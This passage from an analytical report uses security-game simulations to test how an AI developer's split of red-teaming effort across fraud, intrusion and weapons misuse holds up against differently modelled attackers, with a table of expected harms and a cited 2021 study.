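Simulations can show how much an allocation depends on assumptions that the developer can't test. The simulated attackers should include some who don't follow quantal response, as in the computer-network study described earlier, because a plan will do well against the attacker it was designed for.

*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) used three kinds of attacker in 90 simulated games about inspecting network traffic. One followed quantal response, another followed prospect theory, and the third saw all probabilities as closer to equal than they were. On average, planning for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than planning for the actual attacker in every setting. A neural network that learned from past results, without any information about the kind of attacker, did almost as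 well as a method that was given this information. But it was trained on 5,000 examples per game, each with a randomly chosen defence and the exact result, and no AI developer has data like that.

In the eight-week example, five kinds of simulated attacker give these expected harms:

| Simulated attacker | Best plan for λ = 1 | Four weeks each on intrusion and weapons | Even split | All on weapons |
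|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows quantal response at λ = 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| Doesn't notice the testing | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
| Never considers a second category | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| Picks the best option 90% of the time, otherwise any at random | 1.94 | 1.78 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| Follows the model, except that one in 100 always attempts weapons | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.56 | 1.92 |

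The third row assumes that 72% of potential attackers consider only fraud, 26% only intrusion and 2% only weapons. It also assumes that each attacker decides whether to attempt that one category by quantal response.

The plan designed for λ = 1 clearly beats the even split in four of the five rows and practically ties with it in the other. The four-and-four plan does slightly better than the λ = 1 plan against three of the five attackers and slightly worse against the other two. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by roughly following the model's allocation, without knowing λ precisely.

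The fourth row is the exception: when one attempt in 40 is a random choice of weapons, putting all red-teaming effort into weapons beats every other plan in the table. The developer should focus its remaining scrutiny on this case by asking experts how often someone might attempt a weapons attack for reasons unrelated to its chance of success, and working out how high that rate would have to be to change the allocation.
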